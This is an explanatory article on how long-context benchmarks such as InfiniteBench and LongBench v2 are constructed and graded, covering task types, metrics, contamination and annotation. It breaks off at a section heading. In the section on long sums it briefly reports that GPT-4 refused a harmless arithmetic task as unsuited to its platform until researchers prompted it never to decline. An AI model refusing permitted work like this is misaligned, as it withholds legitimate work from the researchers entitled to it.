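# How long-context benchmarks are built and scored: multiple choice and written answers in LongBench v2 and InfiniteBench

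## What long-context benchmarks test and how answers are graded

A long-context benchmark tests language models on questions that each come with a very long text. The text can be a novel, a financial report, a software project or a list of numbers, and ranges from about ten thousand words to a million or more. The model receives the text and question together and returns an answer, which a program compares with the one the benchmark's makers consider correct. The model's score is the share of right answers or an average of partial credit.

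Two benchmarks from 2024 show the main choices in designing long-context tests. *∞BENCH* (read "InfiniteBench"; Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has twelve tasks, most of which require the model to write its own answer. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Both teams worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing and wanted to test more than whether a model can accept a long text.

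### Tokens and context windows

A language model reads text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. In English a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. The ratio varies with the language, the kind of text and the model.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and counts the model's output towards the limit, including any reasoning before the answer. The room for input text is therefore smaller than the advertised figure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but at most 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

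Context windows of about a million tokens are common among leading models in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. So does Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, and so does the newest model from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). A few smaller companies report larger windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a figure of 4 million tokens, and Mirendil (2026) reports up to 10 million for its model Fern. When Zhang and colleagues ran their first tests, GPT-4's window was 128,000 tokens and Claude 2's was 200,000.

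A model's context window limits how much text it can take in, but doesn't determine how well it uses that text. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested RWKV-4-World-7B, which can process input of any length because its memory use stays constant. Its developers had trained it on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. On the easiest task in the benchmark, repeating a five-digit number from somewhere in a long text, it produced gibberish and scored zero. The researchers attributed the failure to the model's training rather than its architecture.

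Partial failure is more common. YaRN-Mistral, an open model that its developers had extended to handle 128,000 tokens, found the five-digit number 92.71% of the time. But it scored 0% on looking up one entry in a long file of random-looking keys and values, where the right entry has the same format as the wrong ones. Shortening the inputs for some tasks generally raised scores, even though the models could technically handle the longer versions.

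Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot", on the same page that lists million-token windows for its recent models. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own products. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) presents a public leaderboard at Stanford that runs recent models on the same long-context tasks. Mai and Attia built it because a model that can accept a long text may not be able to use it well.

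### The main kinds of task

Most long-context tests draw on a small stock of task types:

- Retrieval of a planted fact: somewhere in hundreds of pages of filler stands the sentence "The pass key is 98762", and the model must return the number.
- Question answering: how much money did a certain character spend on lunch over the whole novel?
- Summarisation: tell the plot of this novel in a page or two.
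- Multiple choice: which of four people in this detective story is the killer?
- Code: what value does this function return, given that it calls a second function, which calls a third?
- Calculation: what is the median of this list of many thousands of numbers?

Retrieval tests, often called "needle in a haystack" tests, are popular because a program can produce them at any length and in any quantity. They are also the easiest tests. In Zhang and colleagues' first results, GPT-4 scored 100 on the pass key retrieval task and 22.22 on written questions about English novels. This gap is not a clean measure of difficulty because the two tasks call for very different answers, but the researchers also found retrieval easier for their models in general and noted that it is easy for people too.

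Designers have since made retrieval harder. In a task OpenAI published as MRCR, the model reads a long invented conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. The model must return the second of those poems. Searching for the word "tapir" is not enough, because the model has to tell several near-identical passages apart and count them.

A text can be long in two ways. A novel is long because its story is long, and a question about it may depend on chapters far apart. In the question-answering tasks of RULER, another benchmark from 2024, the question concerns one or a few short passages, and the program adds irrelevant passages until the input reaches the length the tester has set. Mai and Attia liken this to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step gives the model a set of passages, only some of which are relevant. Doing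 well on these tasks shows that a model can ignore irrelevant passages, but not that it can follow a long argument.

Multiple choice is a format that can be used with nearly any type of task. LongBench v2 has four-option questions about legal documents, software projects, tables, chat histories and translation from Kalamang, a language the model has to learn from a vocabulary book in the prompt. InfiniteBench uses the format less, with one set of four-option questions and one set of open questions about the same English novels.

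### How a grader turns answers into scores

A short program grades multiple-choice answers by looking for a letter from A to D in the model's response and comparing it with the answer key, so nobody has to judge wording. Zhang and colleagues gave a score of zero whenever the model failed to name one of the options.

Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. Exact match gives credit only when the answer is identical to the reference, which works well for a five-digit number but badly for a sentence. Word overlap gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the reference. Token F1 measures this overlap for short answers, and ROUGE-L, which also accounts for word order, measures it for summaries. A correct answer worded differently from the reference loses points under both. The newest method uses a second language model, called an LLM judge, to check whether the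 answer agrees with the reference.

Some tasks need their own scoring rules. For very long sums, Zhang and colleagues had the model write down the running total after every step and counted how many totals were right before the first mistake. In MRCR, the model must put a random string of characters in front of the poem it reproduces. If the string is missing, the score is zero. Otherwise, a program measures how closely the text matches the original.

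LongBench v2 calls F1 and ROUGE unreliable and objects that LLM judges can be costly and biased, so every question in it has four options. InfiniteBench uses a mixture of metrics and acknowledges as a limitation that exact match depends on how the tester words the prompt and extracts the answer, so a new model may require a redesign. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to a program that searches a response for the letter of the chosen option.

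### From a score to understanding

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A history exam with too much reading for the time allowed partly measures reading speed, and careful marking can't fix that.

InfiniteBench (Zhang et al.) says that its tasks require understanding connections across long stretches of text, so retrieving a handful of passages should not be enough. LongBench v2 (Bai et al.) opens by asking whether models truly comprehend the long texts they process, meaning whether they understand, learn from and reason about the content. A score can't show whether a model did any of this, because the tester sees only a letter or a few words, which the model could have reached in several ways.

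A model can answer a question about a novel correctly without understanding the novel. It can guess, which earns 25% on average with four options, or it can rule out options that look wrong even without the text. It may have seen the novel, its film adaptation or essays about it in training, which is why Zhang and colleagues changed the names of main characters. It can also find one passage that shares words with the question and answer from that alone, a useful skill that doesn't require understanding the rest of the book. A model may also understand the text but lose the point because it phrased its answer differently from the reference.

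The texts for InfiniteBench's Chinese questions, most of them whole novels or longer, average about 2.07 million tokens, but GPT-4 could take in only 128,000. The researchers cut the middle out of texts that were too long and joined the two ends, which left GPT-4 with roughly 6% of a text of average length. In one of the first InfiniteBench results, GPT-4 still had the best score of the four models on this task, 23.06, but that score does not measure comprehension of whole books.

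A high score on a long-context benchmark shows deep understanding of the text only if testers can rule out other explanations for the score. What they need to rule out depends largely on the designers' decisions.

### From 10,000 tokens to two million words

Models' context windows outgrew the early long-context benchmarks in 2023. Long Range Arena, from 2020, had six tasks on text, images and mathematics, with inputs of around 10,000 tokens. Three more benchmarks followed in 2023: the first LongBench, also at about 10,000 tokens, LooGLE, at about 20,000, and L-Eval, whose texts ran from 4,000 to 60,000. These lengths suited the models of the time. Developers had typically trained them on no more than 8,000 tokens at a time, because the computation that standard attention needs grows with the square of the input length. Later that year, companies began to offer windows of 100,000 and 200,000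 tokens, and a typical test filled a tenth of the window or less.

InfiniteBench appeared in February 2024 to close that gap. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first benchmark with an average length above 100,000 tokens. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Kimi-Chat and YaRN-Mistral. GPT-4 scored highest, averaging 45.63 across the twelve tasks.

By the end of 2024, length was no longer the main complaint about long-context benchmarks. Models had perfect scores on needle-in-a-haystack tests, and Bai and colleagues argued that too many existing questions could be answered from one place in the text. They released LongBench v2 that December with harder questions, which a panel of models and a human reviewer had screened for difficulty. The reviewers were experts who could search the documents and could give up after 15 minutes, and they answered 53.7% correctly. The best model that answered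 directly reached 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 57.7%. The comparison favors the model a little because 15 minutes is not long for a document with a median length of 54,000 words.

Both benchmarks are still in use. Mai and Attia took two of the five tasks in their September 2025 leaderboard from InfiniteBench: the four-option questions and the summaries, both on English novels. They dropped every text longer than 128,000 tokens, counted by splitting at spaces, although the models they tested had context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. In December 2026 Subquadratic reported that SubQ Savant scores 92.6% on RULER with inputs of 4 million tokens and 68% on LongBench v2. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differ, but a model that does this well at retrieval and aggregation across 4 million tokens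 still gets about one in three LongBench v2 questions wrong, and most of those questions concern texts a small fraction of that length.

| | InfiniteBench | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| Items | 3,946 | 503 |
| Length of texts | About 200,000 tokens on average | 8,000 to 2 million words; median 54,000, mean 104,000 |
| Languages | English and Chinese | English |
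| Tasks | 12 tasks on retrieval, code, mathematics, novels and dialogue | 20 subtasks on single documents, sets of documents, learning from a text, chat histories, code and structured data |
| Form of answer | Written answers in ten tasks, four options in two | Four options throughout |
| Metrics | Several, among them exact match and ROUGE-L | Accuracy |
| Who wrote the questions | Human annotators for five tasks, programs for seven | 97 annotators, about documents they had read or used themselves |

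In the row on length, the InfiniteBench figure is in tokens and the LongBench v2 figure is in words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the LongBench v2 mean of 104,000 words is nearly 140,000 tokens. The InfiniteBench mean is about 214,000 tokens, but it would be about 121,000 without the Chinese questions, which number only 189 but have extremely long texts. Excluding those questions, the average inputs in the two benchmarks are similar in length.

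## Choosing texts and tasks: the InfiniteBench mix

Computer programs produced 2,680 of InfiniteBench's 3,946 items, or about two-thirds. These items come from seven of the twelve tasks, in which a program generates a text or alters an existing one and records the correct answer. People prepared the other 1,266 items, which concern novels and software projects. The table below uses plain names for the tasks and gives average lengths in tokens.

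| Task | Source of the text | Made by | Items | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key | Irrelevant filler | Program | 590 | 122,400 | 2 |
| Ten-digit number | Irrelevant filler | Program | 590 | 122,400 | 4 |
| Key-value lookup | Generated file of random strings | Program | 500 | 121,100 | 22.7 |
| Function chains | Generated Python code | Program | 400 | 75,200 | 1.3 |
| Finding a number | Generated list of numbers | Program | 350 | 87,900 | 1.3 |
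| Long sums | Generated arithmetic expression | Program | 50 | 43,900 | 43,900 |
| Masked names | Film and drama scripts | Program | 200 | 103,600 | 3.4 |
| Planted bugs | Python software projects | People | 394 | 114,700 | 4.8 |
| Summaries | English novels | People | 103 | 103,500 | 1,100 |
| Written questions | English novels | People | 351 | 192,600 | 4.8 |
| Four-option questions | English novels | People | 229 | 184,400 | 5.3 |
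| Written questions | Chinese novels | People | 189 | 2,068,600 | 6.3 |

The three retrieval tasks at the top account for 43% of the items, and the four tasks on novels account for 22%. Each task has its own typical length, so a difference between a model's scores on two tasks may reflect length as well as the ability being tested. Apart from the summaries and the long sums, correct answers average less than 23 tokens.

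### Texts that a program generates

A program generates the 590 items in the pass key task by hiding a five-digit number at 59 evenly spaced positions, with ten items for each position. Testers can then plot accuracy against position to see whether a model misses information in the middle of its input. Zhang and colleagues did this for three tasks and found no consistent pattern across their four models. Kimi-Chat's accuracy on key-value lookup collapsed in the middle only because the researchers had cut that part of the text to fit the model's input limit.

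The pass key task tests only whether a model can find a passage that doesn't belong. The number appears twice in the hidden text, labeled as the pass key, and the prompt includes an instruction to look for something important, so a model can succeed without understanding the filler.

The next task keeps the same layout but uses ten-digit numbers with runs of the same digit, such as 9998877762. In early trials, the researchers had noticed that models struggle with repeated digits. YaRN-Mistral's score fell from 92.71% on the previous task to 56.61% on this one. Since little else differs between the two tasks, the drop suggests that the model often found the right sentence but copied the number wrongly.

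In the key-value lookup task, every entry in the file is a pair of long random strings, so the target looks like all the other entries. The task tests precise matching among similar strings, not understanding of meaning, and any text editor's search function could find the answer.

The function-chain task uses small Python functions that add or subtract a number and call at most one other function. Suppose function A adds 4 to the result of function B, and function B subtracts 1 from its input. For an input of 3, B returns 2, so A returns 6. The depth of a chain is the number of calls that follow from the first one, which is 1 in this example and 2 to 10 in the benchmark.

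Zhang and colleagues designed the function chains to test whether a model can keep track of an intermediate result, but the model also has to find each function among 75,000 tokens of similar code. It could answer wrongly because it failed to find a function, made an arithmetic mistake or lost its place in the chain. Breaking the scores down by chain depth wouldn't separate these causes, because every extra step adds another search and another calculation.

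In the number-finding task, the model reads a long list and must return one of seven values: the three largest, the three smallest or the median. The researchers say this requires the model to observe the whole list. That is truer of the median than of the extremes, a difference that a single score for the task hides. A model that ignored half of a randomly ordered list would still have an even chance of seeing the largest number, but it would almost certainly get the median wrong.

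The long sums require the most complete reading, since one missed number makes every later total wrong. The model also has to write down each running total, which takes tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-4 tended to refuse on the grounds that the platform wasn't meant for such work, so the researchers had to write a prompt telling it never to decline. It still scored 0.01 out of 100, and the other three models scored zero. These scores are too low to show whether a model adds badly or won't produce such a long answer.

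### Film scripts and software projects

Two tasks alter real material. In one, the dialogue task, a program takes an English film or drama script, hides one occurrence of a character's name and asks the model to supply it. If the script has fewer than 100,000 tokens, as a typical film script does, the program pads it with other scripts. The padding makes the input longer but adds no useful clues, which are in the scenes around the hidden name and in how the characters speak elsewhere in the same script.

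A model might also answer from memory of the film. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, studied a similar task, identifying the speaker in a television show. GPT-4o scored 78.2% with the original names and 32.0% after the researchers replaced them. Zhang and colleagues describe replacing names in novels but not in scripts, so a correct answer on their dialogue task may come from memory rather than an understanding of the characters.

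For the bug-finding task, the team downloaded projects of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens from PyPI, a public library of Python software. They joined the files of each project into one long text, with each file's location written above its contents. Three of the researchers then put an obvious error into one function per project. They used six methods:

- deleting the declaration of a variable the function needs
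- calling a function with the wrong number of arguments
- creating an infinite loop
- breaking the indentation
- using the name of a variable or function that doesn't exist
- making a blatant syntax error, such as leaving a bracket open

The researchers gave the model four functions to choose from after the open version proved too hard. The errors require different amounts of context to find. An open bracket is visible in the function itself, but to notice a wrong number of arguments, the model must find the definition of the function being called, possibly in a different file. The task's score doesn't show whether a model can connect code across files in this way. The options also create a shortcut, since a search program could extract the four functions and give the model only those. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask testers not to do it.

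### Questions about novels

The tasks on novels come closest to ordinary reading. The researchers collected novels from websites, citing the study-guide sites SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, and filtered them by hand. For the summary task, they took reference summaries from the web and removed comments and other extra material. They wrote the questions themselves to require two kinds of reasoning.

Aggregation means collecting scattered pieces of information and combining them. The InfiniteBench paper gives the example "How much money in total did A spend on lunch?" To answer it, a reader has to find every lunch in the book and add up what A paid, so missing even one makes the answer wrong.

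Filtering means picking out one case from several similar ones. In the researchers' example, the question is what color dress A wore at the second meeting between A and B. A reader has to find the meetings, put them in order, and look for the dress in the second. This usually requires more than one passage, but if the narrator remarks that the two are meeting for the second time, a model can answer from that scene alone.

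Both kinds of question test several abilities at once, as real reading does. A correct answer to a good aggregation question is strong evidence that the model found all the relevant passages, because it is hard to reach the right total otherwise. A wrong answer is much less informative, since the model might have missed a passage, confused two characters or added badly. Summaries cover more of the book than any single question, but a model can write a plausible one from the main events alone.

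The researchers annotated the data themselves, without pay, and at least two other annotators checked each annotation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the work was tiring and that some errors remain. Aggregation questions are especially prone to error, because an annotator who misses one detail, such as a lunch, records a wrong total, and a checker who reads the same passages may confirm it. The length of the Chinese novels makes missed details more likely.

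*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a recent revision of another long-document benchmark, gives an idea of how common such problems can be. It changes 106 of the original 1,082 annotations, or almost 10%. In 38 cases it changes the question and keeps the answer, because the document supported more than one reading. One question asked for a company's "total debt", which has several defensible values depending on whether it includes leases and short-term borrowing. The lunch question could have the same problem if, say, A also pays for a friend's meal.

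### Key entity replacement

Models often know famous novels from training. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested this by asking models to fill in a missing name in a passage from a book. It found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 got the name wrong, they were more likely to offer a character from a book they had memorised than one from a book they hadn't. The risk that a model already knows the book is high for InfiniteBench, since books with study guides tend to be widely discussed online.

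Zhang and colleagues responded with key entity replacement. Annotators choose the prominent names in a novel, such as those of the main characters, and replace them with unrelated ones. The researchers call the results "fake novels". Annotators make the same changes in the questions, answers and reference summaries. All the English tasks share one set of altered novels. The researchers left some books unchanged because they were new or little known and the models couldn't identify them.

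The procedure works best when the answer is a name. If a question asks who committed the murder, a model that remembers the original culprit will give a name that no longer appears in the book. The procedure offers less protection when the answer is a detail that renaming doesn't change, such as the color of a dress. A model that recognises the plot may also be able to match the new names to the old ones.

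Jiang and Ferraro's experiments support the idea that renaming characters weakens models' recall of a text. They asked models to name the source of a short passage and found that accuracy fell most when they gave the characters names from a different culture, such as Chinese names in an American comedy. Placeholders and new names from the same culture had less effect. They also checked whether renaming made the questions harder for people, and human accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, although only three people took part. The effect on models varied greatly by task. GPT-4o lost 46.2 points at guessing speakers but only 4 on questions about personality in novels.

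*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on naming the culprit in old mystery stories. Accuracy dropped noticeably when Gupta replaced all the characters' names, but it was higher when the new names came from Harry Potter or from film stars. This suggests that the choice of new names matters, but the evidence is weak because the paper's abstract describes the opposite effect for famous names.

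A stricter method is to change the facts. *LastingBench* (2025) uses a reasoning model to find the evidence for an answer, then rewrites that evidence to contradict the original, for instance by changing Dubai to Mars. A model that answers from memory will then be wrong. In a novel, though, a changed fact may contradict something 300 pages later. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used annotators to prevent this. They replaced keywords and phrases throughout the text, question and answer, then reviewed the result and revised the replacements until no conflicts remained.

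*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists InfiniteBench's natural-text tasks as having no protection against leaked answers. That is too harsh, because renaming removes some of the easiest clues. But renaming protects only partially, and it doesn't show how much a model still remembers about a particular book.

### Synthetic and natural texts

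With generated texts, designers can use a program to make a task longer, move the answer and produce new items with a correct answer key, with almost no effort. New random numbers also can't be in a model's training data. To measure the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues shortened some of the generated tasks. Shortening a novel would remove part of the evidence and could change the correct answers.

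The main drawback is that the planted information often has nothing to do with the text around it. To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from invented biographies, in which the biography with the answer looks like all the others. They then placed the relevant biographies among essays by the programmer Paul Graham and gave the same tasks to Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B-1M. The model did better with the essays, by 7.9% for finding a single fact and by 28.3% and 88.9% on harder versions that required more facts.

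The same researchers found that some models retrieve birth dates more reliably than facts expressed in words. Both findings cast doubt on the pass key task as a general test of retrieval, because its answer is a number in unrelated text. A model could score perfectly on it and still retrieve poorly from a contract or a novel, where the relevant sentence resembles those around it.

Across 12 models, scores on the generated biographies correlated more strongly with scores on HELMET, a benchmark with realistic tasks (0.853), than with scores on RULER, a synthetic benchmark (0.559). This suggests that a generated text can be useful if the answer doesn't stand out, though 12 models are a small sample and a high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same ability.

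Natural texts offer real difficulty because an author has scattered the information for reasons unrelated to the test, and the questions can resemble ones a reader would ask. But people have to write and check those questions, and models may already know the texts. Yang and colleagues add that you can't tell from a low score on such a task which ability the model lacks.

Several benchmarks try to combine the two approaches. Yuan and colleagues took questions about real documents and added distracting documents until the text reached 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 words. Each question appears at all five lengths, so harder questions can't explain a drop in accuracy as the text gets longer, but the combined text is no longer a coherent whole. For *LooGLE v2*, He, Wang and colleagues automatically collected real texts on law, finance, games and code, and produced 1,934 questions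 with a largely scalable process. The synthetic tasks in *RULERv2* progress from simple retrieval to problem-solving, which makes it easier to see where a model begins to fail.

The mix can also change when people run only some of the tasks. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run tests hosted by the UK government, includes nine of InfiniteBench's twelve tasks. It omits the summaries and the novel questions that require written answers because they need more complicated scoring. In this version, retrieval tasks make up 51% of the items and questions about novels only 7%.

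### LongBench Pro: natural texts on a fixed grid

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, tried to get more control without generating the texts. Their benchmark, published in January 2026, has 1,500 items about documents from the public internet, including news, laws, medical texts, stories, tables and code. It has 25 subtasks in two languages, English and Chinese, and at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Every combination has five items:

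25 subtasks × 2 languages × 6 lengths × 5 items = 1,500 items

This grid avoids a weakness of InfiniteBench, where task and length vary together. Each subtask has the same number of items at every length, so a tester can compare two subtasks over the same mix of lengths. Five items are too few to judge a single combination of subtask and length, because one wrong answer can change the score by 20 points. But each subtask has 60 items in total, and each length has 250. The grid controls for length less tightly than asking the same question at several lengths would, because its documents also differ between lengths.

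Chen and colleagues also label each subtask by how much of the text it requires. "Partial" subtasks depend on one local section, while "full" subtasks need evidence from distant parts of the document. Some full subtasks resemble synthetic ones even though they use natural texts. In one, the model has to rank common words such as "would" and "this" by how often they occur, and in another it has to find every misspelled word. The model has to attend to the whole text for these tasks, but it doesn't have to follow the argument.

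For each document, the researchers had leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft three candidate questions with answers, reasons for the design and worked solutions. Human annotators then checked whether each question fitted its subtask and whether the document supported the answer. They also gave the question to five models and normally kept it only if at least one got it wrong. A specialist reviewed the selected items and sent back any that failed the review.

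In a further review, two annotators independently checked every item. They judged whether each part of the answer was correct and used the responses of five models to look for missing parts. The researchers had found that people are good at judging a proposed answer but can overlook things that models are good at suggesting. If either annotator saw a possible problem, a specialist decided whether to rebuild the item.

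Chen and colleagues audited 300 items spread evenly across subtasks, languages and lengths. The answer was fully correct in 97.3% of them, so about eight had errors. The labels for language, length, subtask and required context were all correct in 99.3%. The researchers describe the errors as minor and estimate that they affect the overall score by 0.96 points. Based on this sample, the true share of flawed answers in the benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 5%. That is low enough for broad comparisons, but a one-point difference between two models would mean little.

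The team also compared three ways of making items, using the same 50 documents: people working alone, models working alone, and models drafting items that people then checked. Three experts then rated every item for fit with the subtask, fit with the required context, authenticity, difficulty and correctness of the answer.

| Method | Average quality, from 0 to 1 | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
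| People only | 0.9484 | Missing parts of answers | Rises steeply with text length |
| Models only | 0.8964 | Easier questions and invented answers | Low at every length |
| Models draft, people check | 0.9609 | None singled out | Rises slowly with text length |

The combined method scored highest, but it beat people working alone by only 0.0125, while the reported spread within each method was about 0.04. The time it saves is a stronger reason to use it than its score. The items that people made alone had the least accurate answers of the three groups, because annotators left things out. InfiniteBench's questions on novels depend on the same kind of unaided search through long texts, so their answer keys may have similar gaps.

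Models that write questions may produce ones that suit their own strengths, and they are unlikely to draft a correct answer to a question that none of them can solve. The five models that screened the questions for difficulty are also among the 46 that Chen and colleagues later evaluated. Keeping only questions that at least one of the five got wrong lowers the scores of those five in particular, which could put them at a disadvantage against models not used in the screening.

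Natural documents also reintroduce the risk that a model will answer from memory. One sample question in LongBench Pro is about the script of the film *Inception* and keeps the original character names, Cobb, Arthur and Saito, so a model that knows the film could answer it without finding the scene.

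## Writing and filtering multiple-choice questions: the LongBench v2 procedure

People wrote the questions in LongBench v2, and language models only tested whether the questions were too easy. In LongBench Pro, these roles were reversed. The format, the pay and the filter all influenced which questions survived, so they affect how the scores should be read. The people who checked the questions also produced the human score reported beside the models' scores.

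### Why every question has four options

Bai and colleagues wanted long texts, hard questions, broad coverage of real uses and reliable scoring. They chose multiple choice because they considered word-overlap metrics and LLM judges unreliable. Every question has four options, so one accuracy figure can cover law, code and translation.

The multiple-choice format also made the construction procedure practical. About a minute after an annotator submitted a question, the website could show whether three models had answered it correctly. It could also time a human reviewer and mark the answer immediately. With written answers, someone would have had to grade each attempt first.

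The drawback of multiple choice is that someone has to write three wrong options, or distractors, that look right to a reader who hasn't understood the text. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies 19 rules from educational testing to AI benchmarks, such as having only one right answer, making distractors plausible and avoiding grammatical clues. Of the 39 multiple-choice datasets it surveyed, 23% reported no quality control. LongBench v2 has much more quality control than these, but its instructions to annotators contain only one sentence about distractors, which asks them to include some so that nobody can guess the answer.

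The right answer is A in about 19% of the items and C in about 30%, so a program that always chose C would score about 30% without reading anything.

### Six categories of task

| Category | Subtasks | Items | Median length (words) | Reviewers' accuracy | Reviewers' median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 7 | 175 | 51,000 | 55% | 8.9 min |
| Several documents | 5 | 125 | 34,000 | 36% | 6.1 min |
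| Learning from a long text | 3 | 81 | 71,000 | 63% | 8.3 min |
| Dialogue histories | 2 | 39 | 25,000 | 79% | 8.2 min |
| Code projects | 1 | 50 | 167,000 | 44% | 6.4 min |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 2 | 33 | 49,000 | 73% | 6.4 min |

The first two categories cover academic, legal, financial and government documents, along with novels and news. For a detective novel, the reader must be able to work out the answer from most of the book, but the text given to the model must not state it. Questions about several documents must require at least two of them, and annotators may not add irrelevant ones, which rules out the padding InfiniteBench uses for its film scripts.

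In the third category, the model has to learn something from the text and apply it, such as operating a device from its manual or labeling new examples after seeing many labeled ones. The dialogue histories include records of language models playing games against each other. For questions about a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about people, places and things, the researchers replaced the names with codes so that models couldn't rely on memory.

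### Turning written tasks into choices

Some of these tasks normally require a written answer. In the original Kalamang test, a model reads a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and writes a translation. A program then measures how many short character sequences the translation shares with a reference. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) uses a version of this metric that also considers word order. Because models tend to add explanations, the researchers had to use a forceful prompt to get the translation onto the first line of each response, then cut off everything after that line.

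LongBench v2 avoids this problem by offering four translations to choose from, but this changes what the question tests. Suppose the options are that a man gave his brother a fish, a canoe, a knife or a mat. A model that finds the word for "canoe" in the vocabulary book can choose correctly without knowing how Kalamang distinguishes the giver from the receiver. To test the grammar, the annotator would need to include an option in which the brother gives the man the canoe.

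The benchmark has 20 translation items, in Kalamang and in Zhuang, a language of southern China. Human reviewers got 75% of them right in a median time of 5.4 minutes, although the median text had 132,000 words. They could hardly have learned to write good translations in that time, so they probably answered many items by looking up a few words and eliminating options.

Multiple choice makes putting events in order easier in a similar way. Four events from a novel have 24 possible orders, so a model that wrote its own answer would have about a 4% chance of guessing correctly. With four options the chance is 25%, and if only one option begins with the right event, the model can find the answer by identifying that event alone.

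Multiple choice works well for questions of interpretation, such as the sample question about the message an author seems to convey through a novel's ending. No single reference answer could cover every good response, but an annotator can write one defensible option and three that the text contradicts. The format added little to the knowledge-graph questions, because a program had already computed a definite answer to each one, and these answers could probably have been scored by exact match.

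LongBench v2 dropped summarisation as a task. *MiniLongBench* (2025) lists six categories in the first LongBench: summarisation, two kinds of question answering, learning from examples, code completion and synthetic tasks. A model could choose the best of four summaries, but recognising a good summary is much easier than writing one. Annotators for LongBench v2 could still ask questions that required summarising part of a text. Chen and colleagues brought back written summaries in LongBench Pro, with ROUGE-L as half of the score.

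### From upload to acceptance

Bai and colleagues recruited 97 annotators who held or were studying for a degree at a top university. About 86% were between 20 and 26 years old, and the most common subjects were computer science (29%), law (24%) and economics (22%). Each annotator could contribute up to 20 questions. The procedure had six steps:

1. The annotator uploads one or more English documents that they have read or used. The website converts them to plain text and rejects them if they have fewer than 8,192 words or overlap heavily with earlier submissions.
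2. The annotator writes a question, four options, the correct answer and the evidence for it, ideally with quotations from the text.
3. Three language models try the question. If all three are right, the annotator has to make it harder.
4. One of 24 reviewers checks that the question meets the requirements, then tries to answer it against a timer. Reviewers may search within the documents, and after 15 minutes they may choose "I don't know the answer". If a reviewer answers correctly within 3 minutes, the question goes back as too easy.
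5. The reviewer sees the annotator's answer and evidence and decides whether the answer is objectively correct. If it isn't, the question goes back.
6. The annotator revises a rejected question and submits it again. After more than five unsuccessful revisions, the question is out.

The first step did not apply to 113 of the 503 items, whose texts came from existing datasets of translations, labeled examples, dialogues, tables and facts. For the other 390, the annotator already knew the document, which makes it easier to think of a question that connects distant parts of it.

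Reviewers rejected 4% of submissions because the question was unsuitable, 7% because it was too easy and 4% because the answer was wrong. LongBench v2 does not report the percentage rejected in the screening with the three models.

The fifth step can miss wrong answers. The reviewer has usually spent less than 15 minutes with a document that takes hours to read, and then sees an answer with supporting quotations. A passage elsewhere in the document could easily contradict that answer. The double review in LongBench Pro reduces this risk.

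### Forbidden questions and rewards for difficulty

The instructions told annotators to avoid five types of question:

- Counting more than about ten things, because most models fail and the question then can't separate good models from bad ones. The researchers suggested asking for a list instead.
- Retrieving a single fact, because models are already good at this.
- Questions that need a lot of specialist knowledge, because a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge and not from poor understanding of the text.
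- Deliberately difficult or unnatural questions.
- Questions about images.

Reviewers also rejected questions that a model could answer without the document, such as a familiar question about a classic novel.

LongBench v2's ban on counting excluded some questions that test whether a model has read the whole text, as InfiniteBench's question about lunches does. LongBench v2 left them out because the models of 2024 were too bad at counting questions.

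The pay scheme rewarded hard questions, although annotators weren't allowed to make questions deliberately difficult. An accepted question earned 100 Chinese yuan (CNY), and a rejected one earned nothing. Annotators received an extra 20 CNY for texts of 32,000 to 64,000 words, 40 CNY for texts of up to 128,000 words and 50 CNY for longer ones. They received another 50 CNY if at least two of the three models failed and the reviewer couldn't solve the question within 10 minutes. A hard question about a text in the longest group therefore paid twice as much as an easy one about a short text. The instructions also invited annotators to help humans "build a moat against AI systems".

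A question writer can earn the difficulty bonus by finding a question that requires more thought, or by making a wrong option so close to the right one that the difference is debatable. Balepur and colleagues found this kind of problem in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test. Its makers used a language model to write extra wrong options, which lowered accuracy as intended but also produced implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer. In LongBench v2, the main protection against such questions was the reviewer's judgment in step five.

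Reviewers earned 25 CNY per item. Collecting the data took more than two months and cost about 100,000 CNY (roughly $14,000), or about 200 CNY per finished item. Bai and colleagues say they stopped at 503 items because of limited resources.

### How the filter changes scores

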